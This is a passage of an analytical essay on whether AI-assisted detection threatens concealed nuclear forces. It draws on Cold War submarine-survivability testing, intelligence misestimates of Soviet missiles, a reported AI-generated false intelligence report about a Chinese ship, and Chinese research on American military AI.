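APL did much of the work at sea, fitting out supply ships as floating laboratories and putting sensors on submarines to measure the water around them. It studied low-frequency sound, magnetic fields, optics and disturbances in the water's temperature and saltiness. In 1974 it flew magnetic instruments on a patrol aircraft, and it was the first to tow a superconducting version. The team also analysed the submarines' patrol habits to see whether crews were following guidance on staying hidden.

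The detection probabilities remain secret, but Rozmus lists weaknesses that the assessments found. The submarines emitted steady tones and brief noises, left contaminants in their wakes, and exposed their periscopes and masts in risky ways. In each case the Navy introduced equipment or tactics to reduce the problem. It used intelligence to help set priorities, but it could quieten a noisy part without knowing how well Soviet sonar would have detected it.

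Official assessments have been favourable. *Minimum Deterrence* (2014), a study released by the Defense Department, cites the government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which found no viable threat to the submarines in the near or middle term but did not rule out a later one. The study puts the programme's cost at about $35 million a year and notes that the Naval Studies Board, an outside advisory panel, had praised the programme's red team, a group that looks for weaknesses as an adversary would.

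Holmboe, Seymour and Rozmus all worked on the programme, and nobody outside it can check their accounts against the classified results. The list of weaknesses is probably the best public evidence that the testing was serious, because testers whose only job was to reassure the Navy would have had little reason to find any.

The programme still missed important things. Its early assessments assumed a surprise attack. New assessments in 1985 and 1986 considered a long conventional war, in which an enemy could sink submarines one at a time, and found potentially serious weaknesses in how the Navy operated the force. Rozmus admits that the programme also "completely overlooked" the damage a spy could do. The spy John Walker had spent three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk. A searcher who has read the patrol orders does not need to search a whole ocean, and measuring a submarine's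 noise would not have revealed that danger.

Writing after the Cold War, Rozmus also asked whether the growing capacity to store and process data might let a navy narrow a submarine's possible location to an area small enough to search. A small project had explored this idea in the mid-1970s, and Rozmus wondered whether to revisit it. Modern AI makes the question more urgent.

### Hunting one's own launchers

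A missile brigade can run a similar test at much lower cost. During an exercise, it logs the position of every launcher, decoy and support lorry. A separate team that has not seen the log searches optical and radar satellite images of the area with the best current models. Comparing the team's list with the log gives a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. Foster's reason for separating hunters from hiders applies here too, since a brigade would be tempted to pass its own camouflage.

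Suppose the crews hide launchers 200 times and the team finds them 30 times. The estimated detection probability is 15%, and the true figure probably lies between 11% and 21%. The breakdown by type of netting may be more useful than the total. If the team found launchers in 28 of the 100 attempts with old netting but only 2 of the 100 with new netting, the brigade knows to use the new netting.

Commercial images are convenient for this, but ordering pictures of one's own hiding places from a foreign company may show that company where to look. The state should therefore order images of much larger areas or use its own satellites. The rival's spy satellites may also take sharper pictures than commercial satellites do. The state can partly allow for this by photographing its launchers from aircraft at a finer resolution than it expects any satellite to achieve.

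### What a failed search proves

Suppose a state's own searchers hunt its submarines on 60 patrols and detect none. The state can then be 95% confident that these searchers would detect fewer than about 5% of such patrols (1 − 0.05^(1/60) is 4.9%), by the same rule that requires about 300 finds in a row to show 99% detection. This holds only if they searched properly every time and the patrols were reasonably independent. American missile submarines had completed nearly 3,000 patrols by 1992, but ordinary patrols don't count as trials of this kind because a Soviet crew that found a submarine had no reason to announce it.

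The rival might deploy a new kind of sensor that picks up a trace in the wake nobody had thought to measure. The 5% limit would still be correct for the old searchers, but the new sensor might detect 1% of patrols or 90%. The submarines may have left the same trace on all 60 patrols. A failed search limits the detection rate only for the methods the searchers tried, under the conditions in which they tried them.

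More patrols would not solve this. If the state thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival has such a sensor, and that it would detect half of all patrols, the overall chance of detection is at most 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. After 600 undetected patrols, the limit on the old methods would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, but the total would fall only to about 5.5%. Five percentage points of that total come from the state's guess about the new sensor, which more searching with the old methods cannot change. The new sensor could also cause a common-mode failure by exposing every submarine at sea.

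A state learns more from measuring signals than from counting failed hunts, because it can use the measurements to work out what a better searcher would need. *Minimum Deterrence* describes American patrol areas as covering tens of millions of square miles. If a sensor could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering 10 million square miles would take more than 80,000 sensors. If better software tripled the range, about 9,000 would be enough. The state can repeat this calculation for any range.

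Acoustic measurements can set a limit on how well any software, including future software, could detect a submarine. When the submarine's sound and the background noise are both well understood, statistical theory gives the best performance that any detector could achieve. The ocean's noise is never perfectly understood, so in practice the limit is approximate. No comparable formula exists for a photograph of a launcher under netting, so a failed search by today's models is much weaker evidence about next year's. The theory also helps only with signals that someone has thought to measure. Holmboe and Seymour quote the remark "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat" from Rear Admiral Wertheim, who directed the Navy's missile office in the 1970s.

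*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) points out that the defending state can build detailed models from accurate data about its own forces, while the searcher has to rely on noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. But the defending state knows much less about the searcher's sensors, its archive of past sightings and any secrets it has stolen. A state with weaker AI also has to simulate the search with worse software than the real searcher would use, so its tests may fail to find launchers that the searcher would find easily.

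### Can countermeasures make up for not knowing?

Edward Geist and the political scientist James Fearon argue that better sensing is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, because the defending state will respond. If they are right, a state can make its forces more survivable without first determining how well the rival's system performs.

Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, combines this with an argument from computer science. Lin's 2025 review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that a searching state has to work out which arrangement of real objects produced its sensor reports. More data rule out some arrangements but also make the calculation harder. For example, twenty sightings of moving vehicles on one satellite pass can be paired with twenty on the next in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. A computer can quickly find the best pairing for two passes, but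 no known method can do so in every case for three or more.

This part of the argument seems weak as a guarantee, for much the same reason as Loss and Johnson's use of the travelling salesman problem. Lin notes that the result concerns the worst case, whereas a commander may face only average ones, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. To find the launchers, a searching state doesn't need to prove that its picture of where they are is the best possible one.

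The defending state can, however, try to make the average case worse for the searcher. Geist and Blumenthal suggest using AI to plan deception automatically. Their "fog of war machines" would combine decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment to produce sensor data that neither software nor people could interpret. Lin adds that the defending state can test such measures in its own attack simulators, while the searching state has to plan without knowing what they will be.

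In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defending state could also respond in many ways, including with decoys and random choices that no software can predict. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could do the same in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

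The main difficulty is that a defending state cannot tune a countermeasure against a model it has never seen. Suppose it hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys. If the rival's software cannot distinguish them, the rival has to strike 1,000 targets. If the software correctly rejects 90% of the decoys, the rival has to strike only 190. The defending state's own software might reject none of them, leading the state to overestimate its protection by a factor of about five. Deception has always had this problem. Geist and Blumenthal quote Paul Bracken's observation that it is hard to prove in advance that a deception will work, and they warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

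The objection applies much more to measures that confuse a searcher than to measures that remove the signal. A paint pattern that fools one model may not fool another, but a quieter propeller leaves less sound for any listening device to detect, and a launcher deep in a tunnel does not appear in any photograph. Random movement also hampers any software that tries to predict a launcher's next position, although a satellite can still see the launcher once it has moved. A defending state that knows little about its rival's models should therefore rely mostly on removing signals and treat decoys as a bonus. Even then, it cannot be sure that it has found every signal, and a searcher may still locate a tunnel by its entrance, which cannot move.

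Countermeasures may also come too late. Pimpale argues that states with weaker AI would struggle to build them quickly enough if a rival with a large lead could produce military hardware cheaply. Fearon accepts that the speed and effectiveness of a response would depend on a state's politics and organisation, and that some responses would themselves be dangerous. Hiding nuclear weapons inside the rival's country, one option he lists, would be far more provocative than new netting. Waiting is also risky. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate may have more reason to strike first.

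Pimpale's objection is weaker for measures that need little AI or new hardware. In 1968 the US Navy changed its submarines' first priority from continuous radio contact to staying undetected, which gave captains more freedom to choose their speed and heading. A state that learned of a rival's new sensor only after its deployment could make changes like this within weeks, but it might wait a decade or more for a quieter submarine.

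## Three Cold War overestimates and how they were corrected

A state that plans to respond once it learns of a new sensor depends on its intelligence agencies to notice the sensor and judge it correctly. The Cold War offers the best record of such judgements, because the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet forces and historians can compare some of them with Soviet documents. American analysts overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, some misjudged the purpose of one of its air-defence systems, and they overestimated the accuracy of one of its missiles.

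### The missile gap

The main American judgements appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA drafted and the other intelligence agencies either approved or disputed in footnotes. Until early 1957, analysts expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shows that this was nearly right. The analysts' evidence came mostly from stations in Turkey that monitored a Soviet test range, and from German scientists who had returned from the Soviet Union.

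The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and began forecasting a rapid build-up.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, December 1957 | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| Main estimate, August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
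| Air Force, December 1960 | up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| Main estimate, June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |

The Air Force also expected up to 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

The forecasts depended heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. In August 1958, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, analysts wrote that the Soviet Union had "the technical and industrial capability" to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Those figures assumed a maximum effort, and nobody had good evidence that Soviet leaders had decided to make one. Analysts leaned towards the worst case because it seemed more prudent.

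The agencies also read the same evidence in opposite ways. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had technical problems, while the Air Force thought it had none and was already being deployed. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower forecasts, which were closer to the truth. Budget interests may partly explain their accuracy, since both services competed with the Air Force for money and had less to gain from a large Soviet missile threat.

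The error persisted in the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which still allowed for 700 missiles by mid-1963 after an "extensive re-examination of all available evidence."

New photographs corrected the error. Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first film in August 1960. By the September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts had positively identified launch complexes for long-range missiles for the first time, and they sharply cut the ICBM figures they had given in June. The pictures showed that Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and were waiting for a better one. The error lasted just under four years in all, but only about a year after the first satellite film.

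The CIA later played down its own part. In a 1968 draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, it accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but blamed the crisis on the impression that Soviet missile and space successes had made on analysts, politicians and the public. This explanation served the agency's interests, but it fits the record, because analysts had estimated the date of the first Soviet missiles more accurately before Sputnik, when they knew less.

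### The Tallinn air-defence system

American analysts named one Soviet missile system after Tallinn, in Estonia, and later called it the SA-5. Satellites photographed its sites early, so analysts could count them, but they disagreed about whether its missiles could shoot down only aircraft or also incoming nuclear warheads. If the missiles could stop warheads, a large network of them might weaken American retaliation.

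US bombers had switched to flying low to avoid radar, so a system that reached very high altitudes seemed to make little sense against them. Some analysts, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, inferred that it must be meant to shoot down missiles. Garthoff says they were wrong, and that American estimators tended to judge Soviet air defences only against American strategic bombers. Soviet planners also had to worry about the other air forces around their borders. The system's high reach is also likely due to Soviet designers starting work while the United States was still developing the B-70, a very high-flying bomber that it later cancelled.

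Analysts knew little even about a system whose purpose they agreed on. CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* judged that the Soviet Union was deploying anti-missile defences around Moscow, but admitted that analysts did not know how the system would work or how well it would perform. About two years later, General Joseph Carroll, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), formally objected that the main estimate was too confident and did not adequately acknowledge that the Tallinn system might work against missiles.

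By 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* treated an anti-missile role for Tallinn as something the Soviet Union might add later. Photographs could not rule that out, because an upgrade might change the radar's performance or the missile's warhead without changing how the site looked. The paper argued that the United States needed little more intelligence on Soviet missile defences in general, since it could already overwhelm a far larger defence than its agencies expected. The exception was an upgrade of Tallinn, which could significantly affect the American position.

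In its introduction to a collection of these documents, the CIA writes that more data on Soviet ICBMs gave analysts more opportunities to disagree about what the data meant, and that concerns about both offensive and defensive missiles lasted well into the 1970s.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did more than photography to calm the dispute. It limited missile defences and banned both sides from giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them for that role. The ban on testing was useful because radar could observe tests. *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, an estimate written after the treaty, called Soviet defences against missile attack "negligible". By then the dispute had lasted at least seven years, and the worry about upgrades continued.

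### The accuracy of the SS-19

The SS-19 was a Soviet ICBM with six warheads. American analysts knew roughly how many SS-19s the Soviet Union had but had to infer their accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land.

Much of the evidence was telemetry, which Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, describes as measurements that a missile in flight radios to its designers on the ground. American stations intercepted these signals, which could show how an engine or guidance unit had behaved, but the Soviets did not disclose the exact aim point. Analysts filled such gaps with assumptions. An early *National Intelligence Estimate* acknowledges that its accuracy figures for the first Soviet ICBM relied considerably on "general state of the art and US analogy". *The Case of SS6*, a CIA article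 about the same missile, says that analysts' assessment of the rocket was "disappointingly wide of the mark" even though they had signals from before lift-off until impact.

According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the agencies agreed in 1974 that the new generation of Soviet missiles had a CEP of at least about 470 metres. After 1976 they generally assumed about 400 metres. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-19 and two other missiles, and analysts concluded that these had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. But according to Soviet documents that Podvig found in the papers of a Communist Party defence adviser, the CEP was about 650 metres for the original SS-19 and 350 to 430 metres for the improved one. The CEP in wartime may have been even larger, because the tests covered about 6,300 kilometres and a wartime flight would have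 been longer.

Historians disagree about what caused the change. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside critics who thought the agency too complacent, examine the same intelligence. Podvig notes that the agencies first contested the panel's view of Soviet accuracy and then moved towards it. Garthoff says the agencies changed their minds because the test results of 1977 and 1978 looked better than expected. The tests seem the better explanation for the drop to 220 metres, which was much larger than the earlier change from 470 to 400.

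An error of this size greatly changed the calculated results of a disarming strike. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance *R* of its aim point is 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²). Suppose an SS-19 warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres, which is about right for its explosive power and the silo strength that Podvig assumes. With a CEP of 220 metres, one warhead has a 72% chance of destroying a silo and two have a 92% chance. With a CEP of 390 metres, the chances are 34% and 56%. If every missile worked, two warheads for each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos would leave about 76 intact with the smaller CEP and 440 with the larger one.

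The lower figure helped persuade many Americans that their land-based missiles faced a "window of vulnerability". It also affected arms control. Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the Carter administration had concentrated on limiting the larger SS-18. After the 1977 assessment, it became willing to accept an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the SS-19.

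CIA analysts revised the estimate between 1983 and 1985. Accounts of the old figure differ, but the new one was about 400 metres, well within the range given in the Soviet documents. The DIA dissented in a footnote. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that the agencies generally relied on the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. Earlier that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Congress that both the SS-18 and the SS-19 could destroy most hardened American targets in an initial attack.

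This correction was incomplete. Officials told the newspaper that the change mattered little because the SS-18 was still accurate enough to threaten the silos. The Soviet documents give the SS-18 of that time a CEP of about 370 metres, so analysts had probably made much the same mistake about it. Podvig calculates that the Soviet missile force in 1991 barely matched the silo-killing capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. He published these documents about thirty years after the original error.

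In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) offers a partial explanation of why officials held on to doubtful figures. He argues that accuracy figures depend on models, instruments and assumptions as well as on where warheads land. The people who produce the figures know how uncertain they are, while those who use them to support a programme tend to be more confident. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger fits the second group, since he often cited the accuracy of the two Soviet missiles when he argued for a new American one, the MX.

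### What photographs could not settle

The Soviet silos clearly show the difference between counting and judging quality, because analysts had to do both for the same objects. According to Podvig, American intelligence knew the size of the silo-based force well. But a satellite photograph of a silo's concrete lid doesn't show how much pressure would break it. American estimates of the pressure the silos could withstand ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. In the Soviet records, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40% could withstand no more than 150.

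An AI targeting system raises all three kinds of question. A defending state can count the satellites, as American analysts counted ICBMs. The system's purpose is harder to establish, because software that helped find Iranian launchers could also search for Chinese ones. The Tallinn dispute suggests that reassurance about how the system is used now would not end the argument, since the owner could change the software later.

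The number a defending state most needs, however, is the detection probability, which is a measure of performance, like the SS-19's accuracy. Outsiders would have less evidence about it than the CIA had about the missile, because a detector needs no test flights whose signals a rival could collect and reinterpret years later. An error in estimating it could therefore last longer than the six or seven years it took to correct the SS-19 figure, unless a war exposed it sooner.

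Team B also worried that the Soviet Union might be developing ways to find submarines without using sound. American intelligence had no information about such a capability, and the panel treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Garthoff says the threat never arose. The panel's reasoning was faulty because its concern would have grown whether or not there was evidence of a programme.

### Underestimates in the 1960s

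These three cases were chosen because they were overestimates, so they cannot show that intelligence agencies usually overestimate. A fair sample would be very hard to assemble. According to the CIA article *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, scoring nearly twenty years of American estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 separate judgements, many of them minor.

There are also important cases on the other side. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet strength. For ICBMs in the 1960s, the figures that Garthoff gives support him:

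| Main estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The actual number exceeded the top of every range in the table. An article in The New York Review of Books was therefore wrong about these forecasts when it replied to Wohlstetter that Soviet forces had rarely turned out larger than the estimated worst case. Even the Air Force, whose 1961 estimate had been far too high, forecast only 600 to 900 launchers for 1970 in its 1964 dissent.

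Analysts also underestimated the number of Soviet weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. In the mid-1950s they had expected about 700 medium jet bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes these errors mainly to misunderstanding what Soviet leaders thought they needed, rather than to a lack of information.

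The ICBM underestimates happened while satellites were photographing Soviet launch sites. Analysts counted existing launchers accurately, and their forecasts for the next year or two were also accurate. Their longer-range forecasts were too low because photographs could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and analysts assumed that its leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" and would not try to match the American force. The missile gap had also been largely an error about future numbers, but it rested on the opposite assumption about Soviet ambitions.

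Garthoff, drawing on an internal CIA review, reports that from 1974 to 1986 analysts overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or modernised Soviet strategic systems and underestimated only one. This count is better evidence of a tendency to overestimate than three selected cases, though it covers one country's estimates of one rival over 13 years.

The errors changed direction over time, and one may have encouraged the next. The low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s followed the embarrassment of the missile gap. Garthoff thinks these forecasts heightened American alarm as the Soviet force grew, and that later estimates may have overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles partly to compensate for earlier ones that underestimated it. Podvig's figures cast doubt on that last point for the SS-19, because even the 1974 estimate overstated the original missile's accuracy.

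## Will AI targeting be overestimated?

American errors about Soviet forces ran in both directions, so history alone cannot tell a defending state which way it is likely to misjudge a rival's AI. The case for expecting overestimates rests on four premises:

1. A defending state cannot observe how well a rival's system finds hidden weapons.
2. Its analysts therefore give more weight to what the rival could do than to what it probably does.
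3. Armed services, companies that sell targeting software and the rival government all gain from a high estimate.
4. No new evidence corrects the error before the state has acted on it.

The premises about secrecy and late correction hold up fairly well. Whether the other two hold depends on who the rival is and which organisation writes the estimate.

### From ignorance to a high estimate

A defending state can't see how a rival's AI scores in tests, but it can test its own concealment by hunting its own launchers and measuring its own submarines' noise. This limits how far it can overestimate a searcher who uses known methods. A state can also consider its silos exposed without overestimating a rival's AI. CSIS notes that private organisations found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite images, so Beijing should expect an attacker to be able to target them.

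Analysts overestimate when they treat a possible threat as the likely one. American analysts did this during the missile gap, when they assumed that Soviet factories would build missiles as fast as they could. Ignorance alone does not bias an estimate upward, since an analyst who knows nothing about a detection probability could as easily guess 10% as 90%.

Some American officials now seem to treat China this way. Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, writes that uncertainty about China's nuclear growth has led them to assume that China has abandoned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and wants to match the American arsenal. Cheng thinks both are possible but not necessarily the most likely outcomes. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, urges both Beijing and Washington to stop assuming the worst about each other's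 intent by default.

China's earlier history is a counterexample to the idea that governments always plan for the worst. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that the size of China's nuclear force has depended on whom its leaders saw as their main enemy. In the 1980s they decided that the force was sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building. They did so even though the force had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which was then nearly an ally.

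After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and its requirements for its nuclear forces rose. States therefore seem to assume the worst about another country's capabilities when they see it as hostile as well as know little about what it can do. The assumption that they will think this way probably holds for China and the United States today. It holds much less well for France, which also hides nuclear missiles in submarines but does not expect the United States to hunt them.

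### Who gains from a high estimate

A missile force can use a high estimate of a rival's AI to ask for more launchers, better camouflage netting or new tunnels. Researchers may also gain from high estimates. Two recent articles on American military AI from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies came out of state research projects, one of which was about AI in the American nuclear arsenal. That project's article, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (丁 and 江, 2025), argues that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and that China should greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces. A scholar who found the threat to be minor would have a weaker case for the next grant, though this does not make the article's findings wrong. The article also calls for international rules and cooperation with Washington, which makes it look less like a request for weapons.

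The searching state's own publicity also encourages overestimation. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting campaign planning and the "kill chain" from sensor to strike. A Chinese analyst could easily mistake such a plan for a description of what US military AI already does. Software companies have commercial reasons to make similar claims, and a government may exaggerate on purpose.

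But many officials gain from a low estimate. A navy that reports its missile submarines as easy to find gives the government a reason to spend the money elsewhere. China's navy and its Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, presumably each want to present their own weapons as safer. The American services behaved similarly during the missile gap, when the Army and Navy gave lower forecasts than the Air Force.

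A military service's best argument may be that its weapons are safe today but will be exposed in ten years unless the government pays for improvements. That argument would lead the service to give low estimates of how well the rival's AI performs now and high forecasts of how well it will perform later. Incentives are therefore a better reason to expect exaggerated forecasts than to expect exaggerated estimates in general.

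### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also inflate a threat when analysts use it to write intelligence reports. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an incident from the previous spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

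According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

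One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding to lead to war and the war to become nuclear, and CNN's sources do not describe either government as close to using nuclear weapons.

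The same thing could happen to an estimate of a rival's targeting system. An officer might ask a chatbot how well American AI can find mobile launchers, and the chatbot might turn alarmist articles into a confident figure. If three agencies used the same model, they might get similar answers and mistake them for independent confirmation. This error would be harder to catch than the one about the ship, because officials could reread the evidence about a particular cargo but would have no similar record of how often a rival's software finds launchers.

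But a chatbot can just as easily produce false reassurance. If it had wrongly told the analyst that a dangerous cargo was harmless, nobody would have sent aircraft and CNN would probably have had no story. The incident is good evidence that AI can create a false threat, but no evidence that such errors are more common than missed threats. Schuler reports that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so both kinds of error probably get through.

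### Hype, trust gaps and late corrections

Wars, leaks and spies do correct estimates, sometimes quickly. Within about ten weeks of the first strikes on Iran, newspapers had published an American assessment that most of Iran's mobile launchers had survived. By contrast, American analysts took six or seven years to revise their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy.

But a correction of this kind may not last. A planner who wants to keep a high estimate can reply that the software has improved since the war, and nobody outside the Pentagon can show otherwise. The correction may also come after the expensive decisions have been made and the money spent. According to Zhang, the Chinese leadership set the scale of its new nuclear force in 2015 and 2016, and China has since built its new silo fields.

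Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, offers a way to think about how beliefs about a technology change. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes three stages:

- In a "hype period", people think a technology works better than it does. They trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missiles trusted a mistaken identification and fired on friendly forces.
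- In a "trust gap", the technology works better than people think. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were ready.
- In the calibrated stage, experience has brought belief close to reality.

Horowitz presents the cycle as a simplified model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype.

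The model describes people who use a technology, so it doesn't directly apply to a state judging a rival's system. Users become calibrated because they see the system's mistakes. A defending state doesn't see the mistakes of its rival's system, so it may stay in a hype period long after the owner has left it, and a trust gap could last just as long. The model therefore gives a reason to expect long-lasting errors, but not to expect overestimates more than underestimates.

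Experience with its own AI may partly correct a defending state's beliefs about an adversary's. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so Chinese officers may become more sceptical with use. If their own software keeps confusing lorries with launchers, they may infer that American software does too. Or they may blame the errors on their own inferior chips. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worry.

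A defending state also has to judge how good its rival thinks the system is. If hype led American leaders to overestimate the system, they might order a disarming strike that was bound to fail. Chinese planners who also overestimated it would then be right to fear an attack, even though they were wrong about the technology. Better netting would protect more of their launchers, but it would not prevent the attack unless the Americans realised how well the netting worked.

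### What Chinese researchers fear

The best public evidence about Chinese beliefs is a New York Times review, published on 23 November 2026, of more than 100 Chinese studies. Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, wrote the review and also spoke to experts and former US officials, Stanciuc reports. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst of Chinese nuclear strategy, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a major concern in Beijing.

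Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science make the most striking claim, that American nuclear decisions could take 90 seconds or less instead of 15–30 minutes. The claim is only about how long commanders need to decide, not whether the software can find a launcher.

Suppose the figures are right and apply to an attack on a mobile launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour as soon as a satellite sees it. The launcher would cover 20 kilometres during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. The old decision time would add 10 to 20 kilometres, and the new one would add only 1. Even then, the launcher would be 21 kilometres away, far outside the 5-kilometre radius assumed earlier. A weapon that arrived in six minutes would be much more dangerous, because the launcher would get only 5 kilometres away with the new decision time, compared with 14 to 24 with the old one. Faster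 decisions would therefore matter mostly if the United States also had weapons close to the launchers or could redirect weapons in flight.

Other Chinese writers disagree about whether AI threatens hidden forces at all. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed their work for the Jamestown Foundation. A 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and threaten China's ability to retaliate. But a 2020 article in a Chinese journal argued that drones with ordinary explosives can do little against hardened silos, and that geography makes it hard for them to hunt launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean.

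The submarine debate is similar. Some Chinese analysts think that cheap underwater drones could wait in the narrow passages that submarines have to use and follow the submarines from there. This would matter more to China, which has six missile submarines, while the United States has fourteen. One expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing also considers the Chinese boats inferior to those of other nuclear powers. Other analysts doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the necessary area. Horowitz makes the same objection from the American side and adds that the sensors would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

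### Do the papers reflect official estimates?

The Academy of Military Science is the Chinese military's top research academy, so its researchers are probably closer to official planning than university scholars are. But Semafor reports Zhao as saying that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. If so, many of these papers' writers have never seen an official estimate. That estimate might draw on stolen documents or secret tests of Chinese concealment, which could make it lower than the papers' figures, or higher if those sources revealed something alarming.

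A hundred papers are also much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Zhao writes that American scholars' debates about nuclear primacy (the ability to disarm an opponent) have reinforced Beijing's concerns. If Chinese researchers base their view of American AI partly on American articles, many of their studies may rest on the same few arguments. Researchers who think AI poses no threat to Chinese missiles are also presumably less likely to write about it.

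Some papers on the risks AI poses to deterrence are not about finding weapons. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, the other article from the Shanghai institutes, 刘 and 李 (2024) expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because the technology is hard to trace and spreads easily. They make that point without discussing detection probability, so their article should not count as an estimate of American targeting.

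Spending might reveal official beliefs better than papers do. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, by Zhang's account, and about 620 in 2026, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Zhang attributes the growth mostly to fear that American weapons and missile defences could prevent retaliation. Even if Zhang is right, AI cannot have been the main reason for the original plan, because China set the plan's scale before the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. AI may still affect how large the arsenal becomes, since Zhang expects that to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

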